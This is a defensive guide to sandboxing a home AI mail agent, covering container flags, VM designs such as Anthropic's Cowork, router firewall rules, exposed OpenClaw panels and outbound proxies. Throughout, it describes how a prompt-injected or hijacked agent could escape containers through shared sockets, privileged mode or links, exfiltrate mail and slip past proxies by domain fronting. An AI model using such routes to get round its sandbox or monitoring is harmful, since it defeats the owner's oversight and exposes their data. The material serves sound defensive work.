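The start-up times don't matter for an agent that starts once a day. The most likely attack is an email that tricks the agent into misusing the mailbox, which doesn't require escaping the container or VM. A carefully configured container is therefore a reasonable minimum on the spare laptop, and gVisor is an easy improvement if the laptop runs Linux. A VM makes more sense on a computer that has another use or holds something worth stealing.

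### A container for the mail agent

The following command starts the mail agent in a Docker container on a Linux laptop. It adapts an example from Anthropic, and most of the options also work in Podman.

```
docker run --name mail-agent \
  --user 1001:1001 \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=100m \
  --volume /srv/agent/work:/work \
  --env HOME=/work \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
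  --memory 2g \
  --cpus 2 \
  --pids-limit 200 \
  agent-image
```

The last line names the image, a template that contains the agent and the files it needs. The other lines set the limits:

- `--user 1001:1001` runs the agent as an ordinary user instead of root. Anthropic's example uses the number 1000, but many Linux systems give that number to the first account created, which on this laptop is the owner's administrator account. Because Docker doesn't remap users by default, a program that escaped as user 1000 would have the owner's files. The number should belong to the agent's own account, which `id` followed by the account's name displays.
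- `--read-only` prevents changes to the files that came with the image. An agent, or malware that it has picked up, can't replace a system program with an altered copy.
- `--tmpfs /tmp` provides 100 MB of scratch space in memory, since many programs fail without it. The contents disappear when the container stops. `noexec` prevents programs from starting directly from this space.
- `--volume /srv/agent/work:/work` shares one folder on the laptop with the container, where it appears as `/work`. This is the only place where the agent can save anything permanently, and the agent's account has to own the folder. The next line tells programs to keep their settings there too.
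- `--cap-drop ALL` removes even the short list of capabilities that Docker normally leaves in place. Reading mail and a calendar requires none of them.
- `--security-opt no-new-privileges` blocks a standard Linux mechanism by which certain programs start with more rights than the user who runs them.
- `--memory 2g` and `--cpus 2` limit memory and processor time. An agent that operates a web browser may need more memory.
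- `--pids-limit 200` stops a faulty script from starting copies of itself until the laptop freezes. The limit also counts threads, the parallel strands of work within a program, so a browser may need a higher number.

The command doesn't change Docker's default system-call filter, so the filter stays on. It also leaves the network open, so the agent can start connections to the internet and to other devices on the home network until separate network rules block them.

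With these settings, a restart removes everything the agent has changed except in `/work`. To reset the agent fully, the owner deletes the container with `docker rm mail-agent` and empties `/work`. Deleting the container usually deletes Docker's log of it too, so the owner should save the log first. That log contains only what the agent's program prints to the screen. The agent can alter any more detailed records it keeps in `/work`.

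Docker's background service runs as root by default, so anyone who can send it commands can take control of the laptop. The owner should therefore start the container from the administrator account and keep the agent's account out of the `docker` group, which grants access to that service. Podman can avoid the problem by running "rootless", with only an ordinary user's rights. It may then need the option `--userns=keep-id`, which keeps the user number the same inside and outside the container so that the agent can write to its folder.

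### Mistakes that cancel the protection

A container that starts without errors can still have access to much of the laptop, often because someone added an option to make a program work.

Sharing the whole home folder is an easy mistake because it saves the owner from deciding which files the agent needs. Anthropic advises against sharing `~/.ssh`, `~/.aws` and `~/.config`, which are inside the home folder and may contain login keys and tokens. An agent can copy these even if the folder is read-only. Project folders can also contain secrets, often in `.env` files or files ending in `.pem` or `.key`.

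If the agent can write to the home folder, it can change files that the laptop runs later. For example, Linux reads the file `.bashrc` when the user opens a command line, so a command added there would run outside the container. Docker warns about similar files in programming projects, including scripts that run whenever someone saves a version of the code, and recommends treating every file an agent has touched as if it came from an untrusted contributor. In the mail example, the owner can read the agent's summaries as plain text but should never open a program or script from `/work` on the host.

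Sharing Docker's control socket with a container gives that container full control of the host. Programs use the socket, normally `/var/run/docker.sock`, to send commands to Docker's background service. Some guides recommend sharing it so that a program in a container can start more containers. According to Docker's documentation, an agent with access to the socket could start a new container with access to the laptop's whole disk. Marking the socket read-only doesn't prevent this, because commands still get through. Docker Sandboxes solves the problem by running a second copy of Docker inside the microVM, so the agent can start containers there without reaching the host's copy.

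The option `--privileged` turns on privileged mode, which restores the capabilities that the configuration removed and gives the container access to the host's devices. People tend to suggest it when a program won't start, but a mail agent that seems to need it has some other problem. Podala Narasimha lists privileged mode and shared host folders among the most direct routes from a compromised container to the machine beneath it.

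A symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location, can lead out of a shared folder. Inside the container, a link to the owner's documents doesn't work because those documents don't exist there. The danger comes from programs on the host, such as a backup tool or a part of the agent that runs outside the container, which can follow the link to the real documents. Anthropic advises developers to work out where a link leads before they check whether access is allowed. Software that checks the link's own address first will approve it and then open a file outside the shared folder.

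A hard link is a second name for the same file. Docker cautions that if a shared folder contains a hard link to a file elsewhere, the agent can read and edit that file, and rules based on folder names won't stop it. The simplest precaution is to create an empty folder for the agent and copy files into it. If that folder is `/srv/agent/work`, the command `find /srv/agent/work -type f -links +1` lists any files in it that have more than one name.

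### Anthropic's Cowork

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work on a desktop computer. Most of its users can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic put the agent in a VM with its own Linux kernel rather than rely on users to approve commands.

Only the folder the user chooses to share and a folder for Claude's settings appear inside the VM. Passwords and keys stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store. The VM receives a token with fewer rights for each session, and revoking it doesn't affect the user's own login.

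Cowork offers three modes for shared folders: read only, read and write, and read and write without deleting. The third suits documents that the agent should update but not delete. Those files still need a backup, since an agent that can write to a file can presumably also overwrite its contents. The owner of the spare laptop could similarly share a read-only folder for reference documents and a writable one for the agent's notes. In Docker, adding `:ro` to the end of a `--volume` option makes that folder read-only.

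In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the VM, including the loop that sends messages to the model and carries out its requests. Anthropic liked this design because no program outside the VM could grant an exception. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive email or a tired user could get it to run a command outside the sandbox.

However, if the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working altogether and couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the loop to the host and kept running code inside the VM. It says this made little difference to security, because the VM still controls which files and network addresses the code can reach. That is true of the code, but the change gives up part of the advantage Anthropic saw in the original design. A program on the host now reads untrusted text and acts on it, so flaws in that program matter more than before.

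OpenClaw's optional sandboxing similarly confines the agent's commands and leaves the control program outside. The Docker command for the mail agent is closer to Cowork's first version. If the container fails to start, the owner gets no summary that morning, which is acceptable in exchange for a simpler boundary.

Anthropic also moved local tool servers out of the VM. These are small programs that connect an agent to something else on the computer, such as a database. Some couldn't work inside the VM, and updates to it kept breaking others. The servers now run like any other program the user installs, so the VM doesn't contain them. Docker warns that its own sandboxes don't contain local tool servers either.

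Companies that tested Cowork also reported that their security software, which monitored the host, couldn't look inside the VM for malware. Antivirus software on a home laptop has the same limitation. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Brendan Long's workstation

*My Paranoid Coding Machine Setup* (Long, 2026) describes an arrangement for someone who can't spare a separate machine. Long, a programmer, runs his coding agents in a VM on his everyday workstation, with every permission prompt switched off.

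Long worries that the model will mistype a command and delete everything, or install a poisoned software package. He isn't very worried that it will do harm on purpose. His greatest fear is an attack on the kernel that reaches his own account, records his keystrokes and steals the contents of his password manager. A container that shares the host's kernel would be a weak defence against that, so he uses a VM.

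Inside the VM, the agents use an account without root rights and cannot use the separate administrator account. The agents need containers to test their software, and Long gives them rootless Podman instead of Docker because root rights inside a VM make it easier to escape. On the host, the hypervisor runs without special rights, and AppArmor, a Linux security feature, restricts it further. Because of these limits, an attacker who broke out of the VM would still not control the computer.

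Long's agents need the graphics card for machine learning, but his screen needs it too, and a VM would normally take over the whole card. Long therefore built a separate container for jobs that use the card, and runs it under its own account, which nobody can log in to. The agents send jobs from the VM to a queue in that container. Because graphics drivers give programs fairly direct access to hardware, the container runs in gVisor, which passes only approved types of request to the driver. Long acknowledges that this does not remove all of the risk.

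Programs in the VM kept crashing until Long changed how the VM presented the processor to the guest, though he suspects that faulty hardware contributed. He also had to rearrange the graphics container to avoid a bug in gVisor. A second-hand laptop would probably be less work for someone who just wants an email summary every morning.

Long differs from Anthropic on credentials. His agents need keys for many online services, and the keys are inside the VM, where an attacker who hijacked an agent could copy them. Long has limited what each key permits. He has also capped spending on each key "because Claude doesn't understand the value of money".

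## An isolated subnet with no inbound connections

Even inside its container, the mail agent can send a job to the printer or look for shared folders on the file server. The router is the best place to stop this, because an agent that takes over the whole laptop still can't change rules stored on another machine. The owner gives the laptop its own subnet, blocks traffic from that subnet to the rest of the home network, and refuses any connection that another machine tries to start to the laptop.

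### The terms in a router's menu

Routers offer several features that sound as if they separate devices. Some of them don't do so on their own.

A subnet is a range of network addresses whose traffic to other ranges must pass through a router. Most homes have one, often 192.168.1.0/24. The "/24" means that every device's address starts with the same 24 bits, which are the first three numbers, so the range runs from 192.168.1.0 to 192.168.1.255. In the example, the agent's laptop gets a second range, 192.168.50.0/24. Computers send data in small units called packets, each carrying the sender's and recipient's addresses. If the recipient is in the sender's range, the packet goes there directly. Otherwise, the sender sends it to the router.

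A subnet is only a numbering scheme, though. If both ranges use the same cables and Wi-Fi, an agent with administrator rights could change the laptop's address to 192.168.1.77 and join the home range. A VLAN (virtual local area network) prevents this by splitting one physical network into several at the switch, the part of a router that passes traffic between its sockets. Once the owner assigns a socket or a Wi-Fi name to the agent's VLAN, the switch keeps that traffic separate whatever address the laptop uses.

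A guest network is a built-in router feature that gives visitors a second Wi-Fi network with its own name and password. The router is supposed to keep it separate from the main network. Some makers put it on its own subnet and VLAN, while others only filter some of the traffic, and they rarely state on the packaging which method they use.

Wi-Fi client isolation, or AP isolation, stops devices on the same Wi-Fi network from contacting each other directly. A café might use it to protect customers' laptops from one another.

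Network address translation (NAT) lets every device at home share one public address. When a laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the laptop's private address with the public one, records the change, and reverses it for the reply. An unrequested packet matches no record, so the router has no device to send it to. NAT therefore blocks unrequested traffic from the internet, although its designers wanted to save addresses. It does not protect one subnet in the home from another.

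A stateful firewall checks packets against a list of rules and tracks which connections are open. It can let the laptop contact a website and receive the reply, but block connections that the website starts.

### Why a second subnet isn't enough

Routers forward traffic between networks. In the example, the router has an address in each range, 192.168.1.1 and 192.168.50.1. It will normally pass packets from one range to the other unless a rule blocks them.

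If the owner creates the second subnet and does nothing else, the agent can still reach everything it could reach before. When the laptop, at 192.168.50.10, sends a document to the printer at 192.168.1.20, the packets go to the router because the printer is outside the laptop's subnet, and the router delivers them. VLANs don't change this, because the router still forwards traffic between the networks that the switch separates. The isolation comes from firewall rules, and the subnet and VLAN mainly give those rules a reliable way to identify each network.

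### Rules for the agent's network

The router checks the rules below from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. A port is a number that identifies a service on a machine.

| Order | From | To | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anywhere | Anywhere, if the packet belongs to a connection that the router has already allowed | Allow |
| 2 | Agent network | The router, for address assignment (UDP port 67) and name lookup (UDP and TCP port 53) | Allow |
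| 3 | Agent network | The router, for anything else, including its settings page | Block |
| 4 | Agent network | 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, 100.64.0.0/10 and 169.254.0.0/16 | Block |
| 5 | Agent network | Permitted destinations on the internet | Allow |
| 6 | Any other sender or recipient | Any remaining traffic to or from the agent network | Drop |

Rule 1 applies to most of the traffic, since almost everything the agent receives is a reply. Rule 2 covers the two services the laptop needs from the router. One assigns the laptop an address when it connects, and the other looks up the address for a name such as example.com. Rule 2 should identify the laptop by its network rather than its address, because the laptop doesn't have an address when it first connects.

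Rule 3 protects all the others, because anyone who can open the router's settings page and guess or find the password can delete the whole table. The rule has to cover every address the router answers to, including 192.168.1.1 on the home side and the public address. A rule that covers only 192.168.50.1 leaves the same page reachable at the others.

Internet standards reserve the first three ranges in rule 4 for private networks. The home uses only a small part of one, but blocking all three also covers any network the owner adds later and forgets about. Internet providers use the fourth range inside their own networks, and so does Tailscale, a private-network service. The fifth contains addresses that devices assign to themselves.

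The order of the rules matters because if rule 5 allowed the whole internet and came before rule 4, a carelessly written "allow anything" would also allow traffic to the printer. Deliberate exceptions go above rule 4 and should name one device and one port. For example, the firewall around Long's virtual machine lets his agents reach the internet and, as an exception, a single port on the workstation, through which they submit jobs for the graphics card.

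Many routers divide these rules between two screens, one for traffic to the router itself and one for traffic passing through it. Rules 2 and 3 go on the first screen and rules 4 to 6 on the second. Rule 1 is needed on both and is often there already. Cheaper routers don't have these screens, so the owner has to use the guest network instead. A good guest network is equivalent to rules 3 and 4 plus access to the entire internet. If it has an option such as "allow guests to access the local network", the owner should leave it off.

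The router's firewall can't filter traffic between two devices in the same subnet, because that traffic never reaches it. The agent's laptop should therefore be the only device in 192.168.50.0/24. Other devices the owner distrusts, such as a smart television, should go in a different subnet.

### Four packets through the table

The agent tries the printer again. The laptop sends the router a packet from 192.168.50.10 to 192.168.1.20. The packet starts a new connection, so rule 1 doesn't apply, and the printer isn't the router, so neither do rules 2 and 3. Rule 4 matches because the printer's address is in 192.168.0.0/16. The router discards the packet before it reaches the printer.

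Next, the agent opens a website. The laptop first looks up the site's address through the router, which rule 2 allows, and gets 203.0.113.80. It then sends a packet to that address, which is in none of the blocked ranges. If the owner has permitted the site, rule 5 lets the packet through, and NAT replaces 192.168.50.10 with the home's public address. The website replies to the public address. The router finds the matching record, restores 192.168.50.10 and delivers the reply under rule 1.

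The owner then tries to log in to the laptop from an everyday computer at 192.168.1.30. Rule 1 doesn't match because the connection is new, and rules 2 to 5 apply only to traffic from the agent's network, so rule 6 drops the packet. This can be inconvenient, but it protects the laptop from anything harmful on the other devices at home. The owner can add an exception for one computer.

Finally, a stranger on the internet sends a packet to port 18789 at the home's public address, the port where OpenClaw's control panel normally runs. NAT has no record of a matching connection, so the router has nowhere to deliver the packet. If the owner had set up port forwarding, which sends all traffic for one port to a chosen device, NAT would pass the packet on towards the laptop. Rule 6 should then stop it, but many home routers automatically add a firewall exception for each forwarded port, so it's safer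 to have no forwarded ports than to rely on rule 6.

### How far to trust a guest network

Client isolation isn't part of the Wi-Fi standard, so each maker has designed its own version. *AirSnitch*, a study presented in February 2026 by Zhou, Pu and colleagues, examined how well these designs work. The researchers tested five recent home routers from popular brands and two free operating systems, DD-WRT and OpenWrt, that can replace the maker's software on a router. All seven failed at least one test, as did the business equipment and the two university networks that the researchers also tried.

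The most relevant result for the spare laptop is that all five branded routers let some traffic through from the guest network to the main one. DD-WRT and OpenWrt did not. The researchers found that both kept the two networks on separate internal switches, which also blocked attempts to intercept traffic. Putting the guest network of a TP-Link access point into its own VLAN stopped the attacks too, but only a few of the devices they analysed seemed to support VLANs without new software.

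These results may not hold for every guest network. Zhou and colleagues ran the home routers in access-point mode, in which the router only provides Wi-Fi and another device does the routing. Many homes use this setup, with a better Wi-Fi router behind the internet provider's box, but a router that does its own routing may separate the networks more strictly. One of the five routers offered no guest network in access-point mode. Several makers have released updates since the researchers reported the flaws to them.

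The study assumes an attacker who is already connected to the Wi-Fi, as a hijacked agent on the laptop would be. Several of the methods need close control of the Wi-Fi hardware, which usually takes administrator rights, so running the agent under an ordinary account in a container makes them harder to use. A guest network with current software is probably adequate against an agent that tries other devices by mistake while looking for a printer, but the owner needs a proper VLAN against a skilled attacker.

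A much simpler failure occurs when the main Wi-Fi password is still saved on the laptop, because the agent can then switch networks and get around every rule in the table. The wipe removes saved passwords, but signing in to a personal cloud account may restore them. The owner should connect the laptop only to the agent's network from the first day, and give that network a different password from the main one.

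A network cable avoids the Wi-Fi questions if the owner assigns the socket to the agent's VLAN and turns off the laptop's Wi-Fi. On many home routers the guest network exists only on Wi-Fi, so a laptop plugged into an ordinary socket joins the main network.

### Gaps in the rules

All the addresses so far are IPv4, the older of the two addressing systems in use. Many internet providers also supply IPv6, and a laptop that has both will often use IPv6 first. The IPv4 ranges in rule 4 never match an IPv6 packet, so the agent might reach the file server through its IPv6 address even though the table looks correct. IPv6 also normally works without NAT, and each device may have its own public address. Only the router's firewall can then block connections from the internet to the laptop, and it needs an IPv6 version of rule 6. The simplest fix is to turn off IPv6 on the agent's network, since a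 mail agent can work without it. Alternatively, some routers accept rules that name whole networks, such as "from agent to home: block", and apply them to both IPv4 and IPv6.

A second router can seem to isolate the laptop while leaving the home network exposed to the agent. Someone whose main router has few settings might buy a cheap one, plug it into the first and connect the laptop to it. The laptop then has an address in 192.168.50.0/24, and devices on the home network can't start connections to it. But the new router treats everything on its outer side as the internet, including the home network. When the agent contacts the printer at 192.168.1.20, the new router forwards the packet and uses NAT to replace the laptop's address with its own address on the home network, perhaps 192.168.1.40. The printer replies as it would to any other device on that network.

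Rule 4 on the inner router fixes this by blocking 192.168.1.0/24. The laptop can still reach the internet through the main router at 192.168.1.1, because packets sent to a website carry the website's address as their destination. If the inner router can't block address ranges, the owner can swap the networks, putting the family's devices behind the inner router and the laptop on the outer one. But that is a lot of rearranging for one agent, and the family's traffic would still cross the agent's network, so a router that can block them is probably worth the money.

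A phone can find a printer without anyone typing an address because devices announce themselves to others on the same network using mDNS, which Apple calls Bonjour. Routers don't normally forward these announcements between subnets, so putting the agent's laptop on a separate subnet hides the home's devices from it. Some routers have a repeater that copies the announcements across, often to make casting to a television work, and it should stay off for the agent's network. Unless the router also blocks traffic to the home subnet, an agent can still find the hidden devices by trying all 254 usable addresses in the home range.

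OpenClaw also announces itself through mDNS. Modat, which scans the internet, found 1,487 machines whose announcements were visible from outside. Only 88 of them had a publicly reachable control panel on 28 January 2026, so the announcements mostly revealed that an agent was there. Setting `OPENCLAW_DISABLE_BONJOUR=1` before starting OpenClaw turns the announcements off, as Dubois explains in *How to Self-Host OpenClaw Securely on a VPS*.

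Universal Plug and Play (UPnP) lets a program ask the router to open a port to the internet. Games and video calls use it, and most routers don't require a password for the request. An agent trying to make its control panel available from a phone could open the port itself. Rule 3 blocks such requests from the agent's network, but the owner should also turn off UPnP and the similar protocols NAT-PMP and PCP for the whole house, because some routers let one device open a port for another.

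A rented cloud server isn't behind a home router, but most hosting companies offer a firewall, configured through their website, that can also block inbound connections. The agent can't change this firewall because it runs outside the server. Dubois instead sets up a firewall on the server itself and adds the agent's account to the group that can act as administrator, so an agent that obtained the account's password could turn the firewall off.

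Cloud servers also have a special address, 169.254.169.254 on most large services, where a program can ask for details about the server. If the owner has attached account permissions to the server, the answers may include temporary credentials for using them. The hosting company's firewall may not filter this address, since the request never leaves the company's own equipment. The best protection is to attach no permissions, so that there is nothing to steal. On a server that runs the agent in Docker, this command also blocks the address for containers:

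```
sudo iptables -I DOCKER-USER -d 169.254.169.254 -j DROP
```

The rule disappears when the server restarts unless the owner saves it.

### Listening services and the address they use

A machine can accept an inbound connection only if a program on it, called a listening service, is waiting for one. A newly set-up laptop may have a few, such as file sharing or remote login, and an agent with a control panel adds another.

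When the service starts, it binds to one or more of the machine's addresses, meaning that it listens for connections there. If it binds to 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, it accepts connections only from programs on the same laptop. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it listens on all the laptop's addresses, including 192.168.50.10 and any that Docker or a private network has added. On Linux, `ss -tln` lists the listening services. A service whose local address begins with `127.0.0.1` accepts only local connections, while one whose local address begins with `0.0.0.0`, `*` or `[::]` is open to other machines unless a firewall blocks them.

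OpenClaw binds to localhost by default, but its control panel is often exposed to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, attributes this to mistakes in Docker settings, installation on cloud servers, and users who expose the panel on purpose.

The Docker mistake is easy to make. Inside a container, 127.0.0.1 refers to the container, so the laptop's browser can't reach a panel bound to it. The usual advice is to bind the panel to 0.0.0.0 inside the container and publish the port with `-p 18789:18789`, but this publishes it on every address the laptop has. Docker also writes its own firewall rules for published ports, and these can take effect before the rules of ufw, a popular Linux firewall tool, so the owner may believe that ufw is blocking a port that is open. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:18789:18789` instead makes the panel reachable only from the laptop. Long publishes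 a speech service on his workstation this way. The Docker command for the mail agent is better still because it publishes no ports.

### How many OpenClaw panels were exposed

The clearest early count of exposed OpenClaw instances comes from *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a report by Censys, a company that scans the internet for reachable machines. Censys found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. It searched for web pages with "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control" in the title, so it would have missed any panel whose title had already changed. At least 30% of the instances seemed to be on Alibaba Cloud, although Censys suspects this is because it sees that network better than others.

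The security company SecurityScorecard counted more. Its *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes finding over 40,000 instances in the first 24 hours of scanning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives the figure as 40,214, on 28,663 internet addresses. A single address can hold several instances, so an accurate count of instances will exceed an accurate count of addresses.

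Later counts are hard to reconcile. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, cites Censys data showing two exposed panels on 11 January and 85,478 by 7 April. But CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), also using Censys data, gives 63,070 for 31 March and describes a sharp fall since February. The number can hardly have risen by a third in one week while it was falling. The two counts probably used different tests for a live panel, and a stricter test may explain part of the reported fall. In October, Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, put the number at more than 54,000, again from Censys. *ASTELD* repeats a report of about 500,000 in late March, nearly eight times the CyberDesserts figure, but that number deserves little weight without a known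 method. It is safe to say that tens of thousands of panels were exposed for most of the year.

Censys found that most of the exposed panels still required a token before a visitor could do anything. But a token doesn't protect against a flaw in the software that requires it, and SecurityScorecard flagged 35.4% of the deployments as vulnerable to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on the machine from afar. The attacker would then have whatever access the agent had. According to Infosecurity Magazine, SecurityScorecard also linked 549 exposed instances to earlier breach activity, though this doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw.

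An owner who keeps the laptop behind a home router, forwards no ports and leaves UPnP off is very unlikely to appear in any of these counts. People who rent a server are at greater risk.

### Reaching the laptop without an open port

The simplest way to manage the laptop is to sit down at it. This needs no listening service and no exception in the table, and a faulty network setting can't lock the owner out. It may be enough for one summary a day. A mini PC in a cupboard is less convenient because somebody has to bring it a screen and keyboard.

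The next option is to log in over SSH. The owner adds an exception above rule 6 that allows 192.168.1.30 to reach port 22 on 192.168.50.10. The router should reserve both addresses so they don't change. Another device at home could take 192.168.1.30 while the owner's computer is off, so the address alone shouldn't be enough to log in. Dubois turns off passwords and administrator login for SSH, so logging in requires the key stored on the owner's computer.

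SSH can also carry the control panel. The owner runs this command on the everyday computer and then opens `http://127.0.0.1:18789` in a browser there:

```
ssh -N -L 18789:127.0.0.1:18789 owner@192.168.50.10
```

The panel stays bound to localhost on the laptop, and SSH passes the browser's requests to it through an encrypted connection. Censys notes that OpenClaw's documentation recommends this method for remote use. The owner should leave SSH agent forwarding off. This feature, which is unrelated to AI agents, would let a program that had taken over the laptop use the owner's SSH keys while the connection lasted.

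Allowing SSH from a single address works only at home. To check on the agent from elsewhere, many people use Tailscale, which joins a person's devices into an encrypted private network. Each device starts its own outbound connection to Tailscale's servers, which help the devices find each other, so the router needs no open port. Long added his virtual machine to such a network as a separate device, and his workstation's firewall accepts inbound connections only from that network.

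Tailscale can undo the isolation, though, because by default it lets every device on its private network contact every other. Installing it on the agent's laptop, the everyday computer and the file server creates a path between the networks that the router keeps apart. The traffic is encrypted and addressed to machines on the internet, so rule 4 doesn't match packets whose final destination is the file server.

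Dubois deals with this by running `sudo tailscale set --shields-up=true` on the personal computer, which blocks all incoming connections from the private network. Dubois calls this step "non-negotiable". It works well for a computer that only starts connections, but on a file server it would block the owner too. The more general solution is the access policy in the Tailscale account, where the owner can let their own devices connect to the laptop but not let the laptop connect to anything. Nobody should sign in to that account's settings page on the laptop.

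Tailscale's Serve feature makes a control panel available to the private network, while its Funnel feature publishes it to the whole internet. Cloudflare Tunnel, a rival service, also publishes a program through an outbound connection. Long uses it for his speech service, but first made sure that the part facing the public had no privileges and no access to the graphics card. With either Funnel or Cloudflare Tunnel, strangers can reach the program even though a scan of the home's public address finds no open port. Censys knew of no reliable figures for how many OpenClaw users had put Cloudflare in front of their panels, so the counts of exposed instances may leave some out.

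The keyboard is the best choice for the mail agent, and SSH from one address is a sensible second choice. Tailscale is worth using for someone who travels and is willing to write the access policy before adding the laptop.

### Connections stay out, but content comes in

A firewall that refuses every inbound connection stops attackers from sending instructions directly to the agent, but the agent can still read instructions hidden in emails and web pages. CrowdStrike's *What Security Teams Need to Know About OpenClaw, the AI Super Agent* describes both methods of attack.

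At seven in the morning, the agent opens a connection to the mail provider, which rule 5 allows, and asks for new messages. The reply contains the email with the instruction about the invoices. Rule 1 lets the email in because it is part of a reply to a request from the laptop. The router also couldn't distinguish it from any other message, because the connection is encrypted.

The same happens with meeting invitations, which anyone can send to many calendars, and with web pages, attachments and new skills. An agent that takes orders through the chat app Telegram keeps an outbound connection open to Telegram's servers, and new messages arrive through it within seconds. The laptop has no open port, but anyone who finds the agent's account can message it, and only OpenClaw's pairing codes stop the agent from reading those messages.

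Refusing inbound connections is still worthwhile because it protects the software around the model. A stranger who can't reach the control panel can't exploit a flaw in it or try stolen tokens on it. The rules also limit what an attacker can get the agent to do by email, but the agent can still send data to any destination that rule 5 permits. Malicious software on the laptop could also connect outwards to the person who controls it and receive commands in the replies, which the router would let through.

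## Controlling outbound traffic

The router now refuses connections that other machines start, but the laptop can still start its own. A hijacked agent would use these outbound connections to send the owner's invoices to a stranger, and an agent that misread its task could use them to flood somebody's booking site with requests.

Rule 5 in the router's table allows traffic only to approved internet destinations. A home router can enforce this only roughly, because it usually identifies a destination by its IP address. Large services often share addresses and change them. A rule that allows a mail provider's address today may block the provider next month, or let the agent reach an unrelated site at the same address. A proxy can filter by domain name instead, and it can run on the laptop, outside the agent's container.

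### Four levels of access

| Level | What the mail agent can do | Where data can go |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Summarise files that the owner copies in, using a model on the laptop | The shared folder |
| Model provider only | The same, using a hosted model | The provider, and whatever the provider's own tools contact |
| Allowlist | Fetch mail and appointments itself | Any account at a permitted service |
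| Open internet | Also follow links, look up a café or install software | Anywhere |

An agent that relies on a hosted model can't work without a network, because every step of its loop calls the provider. A small model on the laptop could still summarise messages that the owner had saved to the agent's folder, though it would be slow on an old laptop. In Docker, the option `--network none` cuts the container off from the network. It's worth testing that such a setting actually blocks access. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* records a bug in that runtime, since fixed, that could leave the network open when the user had allowed no domains.

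Allowing only the model provider lets the agent use a much better model, but the owner still has to copy the mail in by hand. Data can also leak through web searches, which some providers run for the model on their own servers. Anthropic notes in its documentation for Claude Desktop that the allowlist doesn't apply to those searches. A hijacked agent could put a line from an email into a search query. A tool that fetches web pages through the provider's servers would be riskier, since the page's address can contain data and whoever owns the site can read it. The owner should turn off both kinds of tool if the agent doesn't need them.

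The agent can do the whole job if the allowlist also includes the mail and calendar services. For a Gmail user with a Claude model, four hostnames are probably enough: `api.anthropic.com` for the model, `gmail.googleapis.com` for mail, `www.googleapis.com` for the calendar, and `oauth2.googleapis.com` for renewing the agent's access. The agent can't open links in emails, but that matters little for a summary. Older mail protocols use different servers for reading and sending, so the owner can allow only the one for reading.

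With open internet access, the agent can check a restaurant's opening hours before it proposes lunch. It can also send the contents of the mailbox to any address, download malicious software and bother strangers.

Ready-made settings may not match these levels. Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets for its agent sandboxes. "Locked Down" blocks even the model provider until the user allows it. "Balanced" permits AI services, software libraries, code-hosting sites and common cloud services. This suits a programmer but is far more access than a mail agent needs.

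### A request passes through the proxy

In this example, an agent requests new mail at seven in the morning. The steps below show how a careful proxy typically handles the request. Some details come from *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper on an open-source sandbox that runs each agent job in its own microVM and checks every outbound connection.

1. Request. The mail tool asks the proxy for a tunnel to `gmail.googleapis.com` on port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic. The proxy can read this request.
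2. Destination check. The proxy compares the name and port with the allowlist. Most proxies refuse anything that isn't listed. Tracekit Box holds an unlisted connection for up to two minutes so that a person can approve it, which is little use to someone who is asleep when the agent runs.
3. Name lookup. The proxy looks up the address only after the name has passed, because a lookup sends the name to outside servers. It then checks the address as well, and refuses one that belongs to the laptop or the home network. It connects to exactly the address it checked, since a second lookup could return a different one.
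4. Encryption. The mail tool sets up an encrypted connection to Google through the tunnel. Its opening message normally includes the server's name in readable form. Tracekit Box requires this name to match the one in step 1, and refuses the connection if the name is hidden.
5. Logging. The proxy records the time, the destination, its decision and usually the amount of data. The log is outside the container, so the agent can't edit it.

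Proxies differ in which addresses they let a permitted name resolve to. The proxy in Claude Code's sandbox refuses names that resolve only to the machine itself, but according to Anthropic it lets a permitted name resolve to an address in a private range such as 10.0.0.0/8. The router's block on private addresses is therefore still useful when a proxy is in place.

### What the proxy can see

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can still record its destination, time and volume. The log can show that the agent sent 40 kilobytes to Gmail, but not whether the agent was running a search or sending a message to a stranger.

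Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns of "domain fronting", in which a program shows the proxy a permitted name but requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. This works only if both sites use the same hosting network and that network allows it. Tracekit Box's name check doesn't rule this out, because the proxy can't read the encrypted request.

A decrypting proxy can filter encrypted requests by their content. It ends the agent's encrypted connection, reads the request, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real server. Normally the agent's software would reject this, because the proxy can't present the real server's certificate. The owner therefore creates a certificate authority, which can issue certificates for any site, and makes the agent's container trust it. The proxy can then see full web addresses, message text and keys, and apply rules such as "allow requests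 that read mail, but not requests that send it".

Decrypting traffic has drawbacks. Programs that accept only a particular certificate stop working. The proxy also handles the owner's mail in readable form, so a flaw in the proxy is more serious. Anyone who steals the certificate authority's private key can impersonate websites to every machine that trusts the authority, so the owner should install its certificate only in the agent's container. Tracekit Box limits this risk by creating a new authority for each job, valid only for the sites whose traffic the proxy has to read.

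Filtering by domain name is a reasonable start for a mail agent that is allowed to connect to only four domains. A read-only token can stop the agent from sending mail and takes much less work than a decrypting proxy.

### Closing the routes around the proxy

A proxy filters only the traffic that reaches it. The usual way to direct programs to a proxy is a setting called `HTTPS_PROXY`, but programs, including malware, can ignore it. Anthropic lists curl, pip, npm and git among the tools that follow the setting, while the built-in `fetch()` function of Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default.

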